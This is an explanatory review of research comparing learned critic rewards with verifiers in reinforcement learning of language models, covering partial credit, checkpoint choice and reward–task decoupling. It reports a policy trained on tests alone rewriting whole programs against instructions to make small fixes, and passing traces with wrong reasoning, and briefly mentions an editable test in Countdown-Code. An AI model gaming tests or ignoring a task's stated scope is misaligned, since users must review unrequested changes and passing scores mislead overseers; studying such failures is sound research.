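Suppose the question is 1,234 × 5,678, which equals 7,006,652, and all four attempts are wrong. If the critic gives the closest attempt 0.3, the furthest 0.1 and the other two 0.2, the advantages are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. The policy then learns to favour the reasoning that produced the closest attempt.

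An ideal critic would not give partial credit. When a question has one right answer, experts never give any other, so the ideal critic scores every wrong answer 0. If the policy gives the right answer with probability p, the ideal score for it is 1/(1 + p). GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of that score doesn't matter, and the advantages are exactly those that a verifier would produce. If partial credit is what helps, it helps because the critic is imperfect. A critic that can't multiply exactly might still give a higher score to an answer with the right number of digits or the right last digit.

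The measurements partly support this. Scores from larger critics correlated more strongly with closeness to the correct answer, especially late in training. RAL also produced nonzero advantages in more groups than the verifier did. Bou and colleagues suggest that partial credit helped most on the chemistry task because the policy started with lower accuracy there.

But another run makes partial credit look less important. Its reward was the verifier's verdict multiplied by the score of an 8-billion-parameter critic, so every wrong answer earned 0. That run can't have benefited from partial credit, yet it reached 77.6% on the chemistry task, 9.7 points above the verifier alone and about the same as the 77.3% from a critic of the same size without a verifier. Something else must have produced most of the difference, plausibly chance variation between training runs. The published confidence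 intervals are only as wide as sampling 800 test questions would make them, so they don't include that variation.

A verifier can also give partial credit. For the chemistry task, Bou and colleagues measured how many atoms an answer got wrong. Ethanol has two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, so an answer with three carbons, eight hydrogens and one oxygen is off by 3. They used this distance to analyse the results, not to train a policy. RAL's lead is therefore over a verifier that only marks answers right or wrong, and a developer who can measure distance to the right answer may not need a critic.

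Numerical closeness to the target can also be misleading. If the target in a Countdown puzzle is 56, an expression that gives 55 may have nothing in common with any solution, while one that gives 112 may need only a different last step. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that being numerically close does not make a Countdown solution valid, though their RAL policy's wrong answers came closer to the target than those of the verifier-trained policies.

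### Where the verifier was still in use

The inferred reward in these experiments did not include the verifier's verdicts, but the verifier still affected the outcome because it was used to clean the data. Bou and colleagues kept only the GPT-5.5 solutions that passed a program's checks, and computed the multiplication answers exactly. Cai and colleagues dropped the puzzles that GPT-5 couldn't solve. Nobody can filter funded grant abstracts or treatment plans like this, so a critic trained on them would learn from the experts' mistakes too.

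All three groups also used a verifier to select their models, since they picked checkpoints by accuracy. Performance often fluctuates during adversarial training, so choosing when to stop could add several points of accuracy. Without a verifier, a developer would have to choose checkpoints another way, such as by a judge's ratings.

The critic's statistics can't replace that choice. In RAL's multiplication runs, critic accuracy fell as performance improved. But when Fanconi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the learned reward could rise, or the critic's accuracy could fall, with no lasting gain in correct answers. They call this reward–task decoupling and saw it more often with denser rewards.

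### Tasks with more room for style

RAL's tasks in the table all have short answers, so a critic has little to judge except correctness. On Countdown-Code, Bou and colleagues also hid the rest of the policy's code from the critic, so the critic could get no clues from that code.

Results so far suggest that an inferred reward falls further behind a verifier as answers become harder for the critic to check. RARO achieved 94% of the verifier's improvement on Countdown, where checking an answer is trivial, and 55% to 60% on DeepMath, where Cai and colleagues say checking often means solving the problem from scratch. On bug fixing, VARL's critic achieved approximately none of it. The three tasks differ in other ways, and RAL's large critics did well on multiplication, even though checking a product also means doing the calculation. But an essay or a treatment plan is harder to check than any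 of these, so the Countdown figures probably overstate how well an inferred reward would work there.

When answers cannot be checked automatically, no one can directly measure how far a policy trained with a learned reward falls short of what a perfect reward would have achieved, because the evaluation also relies on judges. GPT-5 graded RARO's poems, and Bou and colleagues measured how often their policy's abstracts fooled people and language models.

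Which reward looks better can also depend on the evaluation measure. In the story experiment of Damani and colleagues, the policy trained on a language-model judge's verdicts won the most comparisons when another language model did the judging, while the policy trained only on the critic wrote stories with more human-like features. Each policy did best on the measure most similar to its training reward. Having human readers choose between the two sets of stories would have been a better test.

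### What a verifier doesn't check

The comparisons so far use the verifier's result as the standard, but a verifier can pass work that an expert would reject. On bug fixing, Damani and colleagues told every model to correct the code without rewriting everything. The policy trained only on test results rewrote programs anyway, since the tests did not measure the size of the change. A programmer who asked for a fix would have to review a whole new program. The policy trained with VARL's combined reward matched the test-only policy's accuracy, and its edits were about as small as the human ones.

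One published example shows the difference. The program should order a list of numbers so that the differences between neighbours add up to as much as possible. It mistakenly stores the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it writes powers with a symbol that means something else in Python. The SFT model corrected only the powers, so its version still crashes. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and left the rest alone. The policy trained on test results alone wrote a new program that sorts the list and adds up the differences. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives 3, but the order 2, 4, 1, 3 gives 7. The new program was therefore wrong as well as unrecognisable, although on average this policy fixed about as many programs as VARL's did.

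The reasoning behind VARL's correct fix was also weak. The trace suggests that something may be wrong with the sorting and never mentions the powers. Because the tests passed, the trace received the full reward along with the fix.

The same thing happens when the critic is given only answers. Cai and colleagues print a RARO trace for a Countdown puzzle in which the policy tries 20 expressions and finds one that equals 24. The trace wrongly labels 36, 41.459 and 50 "too low", and does so twice for 50. A verifier would have rewarded this trace just as RARO's critic did, because both evaluate only the final expression. Bou and colleagues report that RAL's reasoning on multiplication looked comparable to that of verifier-trained policies, but they judged this by reading examples. If both kinds of training leave the same bad reasoning uncorrected, comparing final accuracy can't detect it.

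A verifier can also be wrong about the answer itself, as the editable test in Countdown-Code was, and adding a critic helped there too. When a verifier checks only part of what matters, as tests do for a bug fix, these results support keeping it and adding a critic for the rest.
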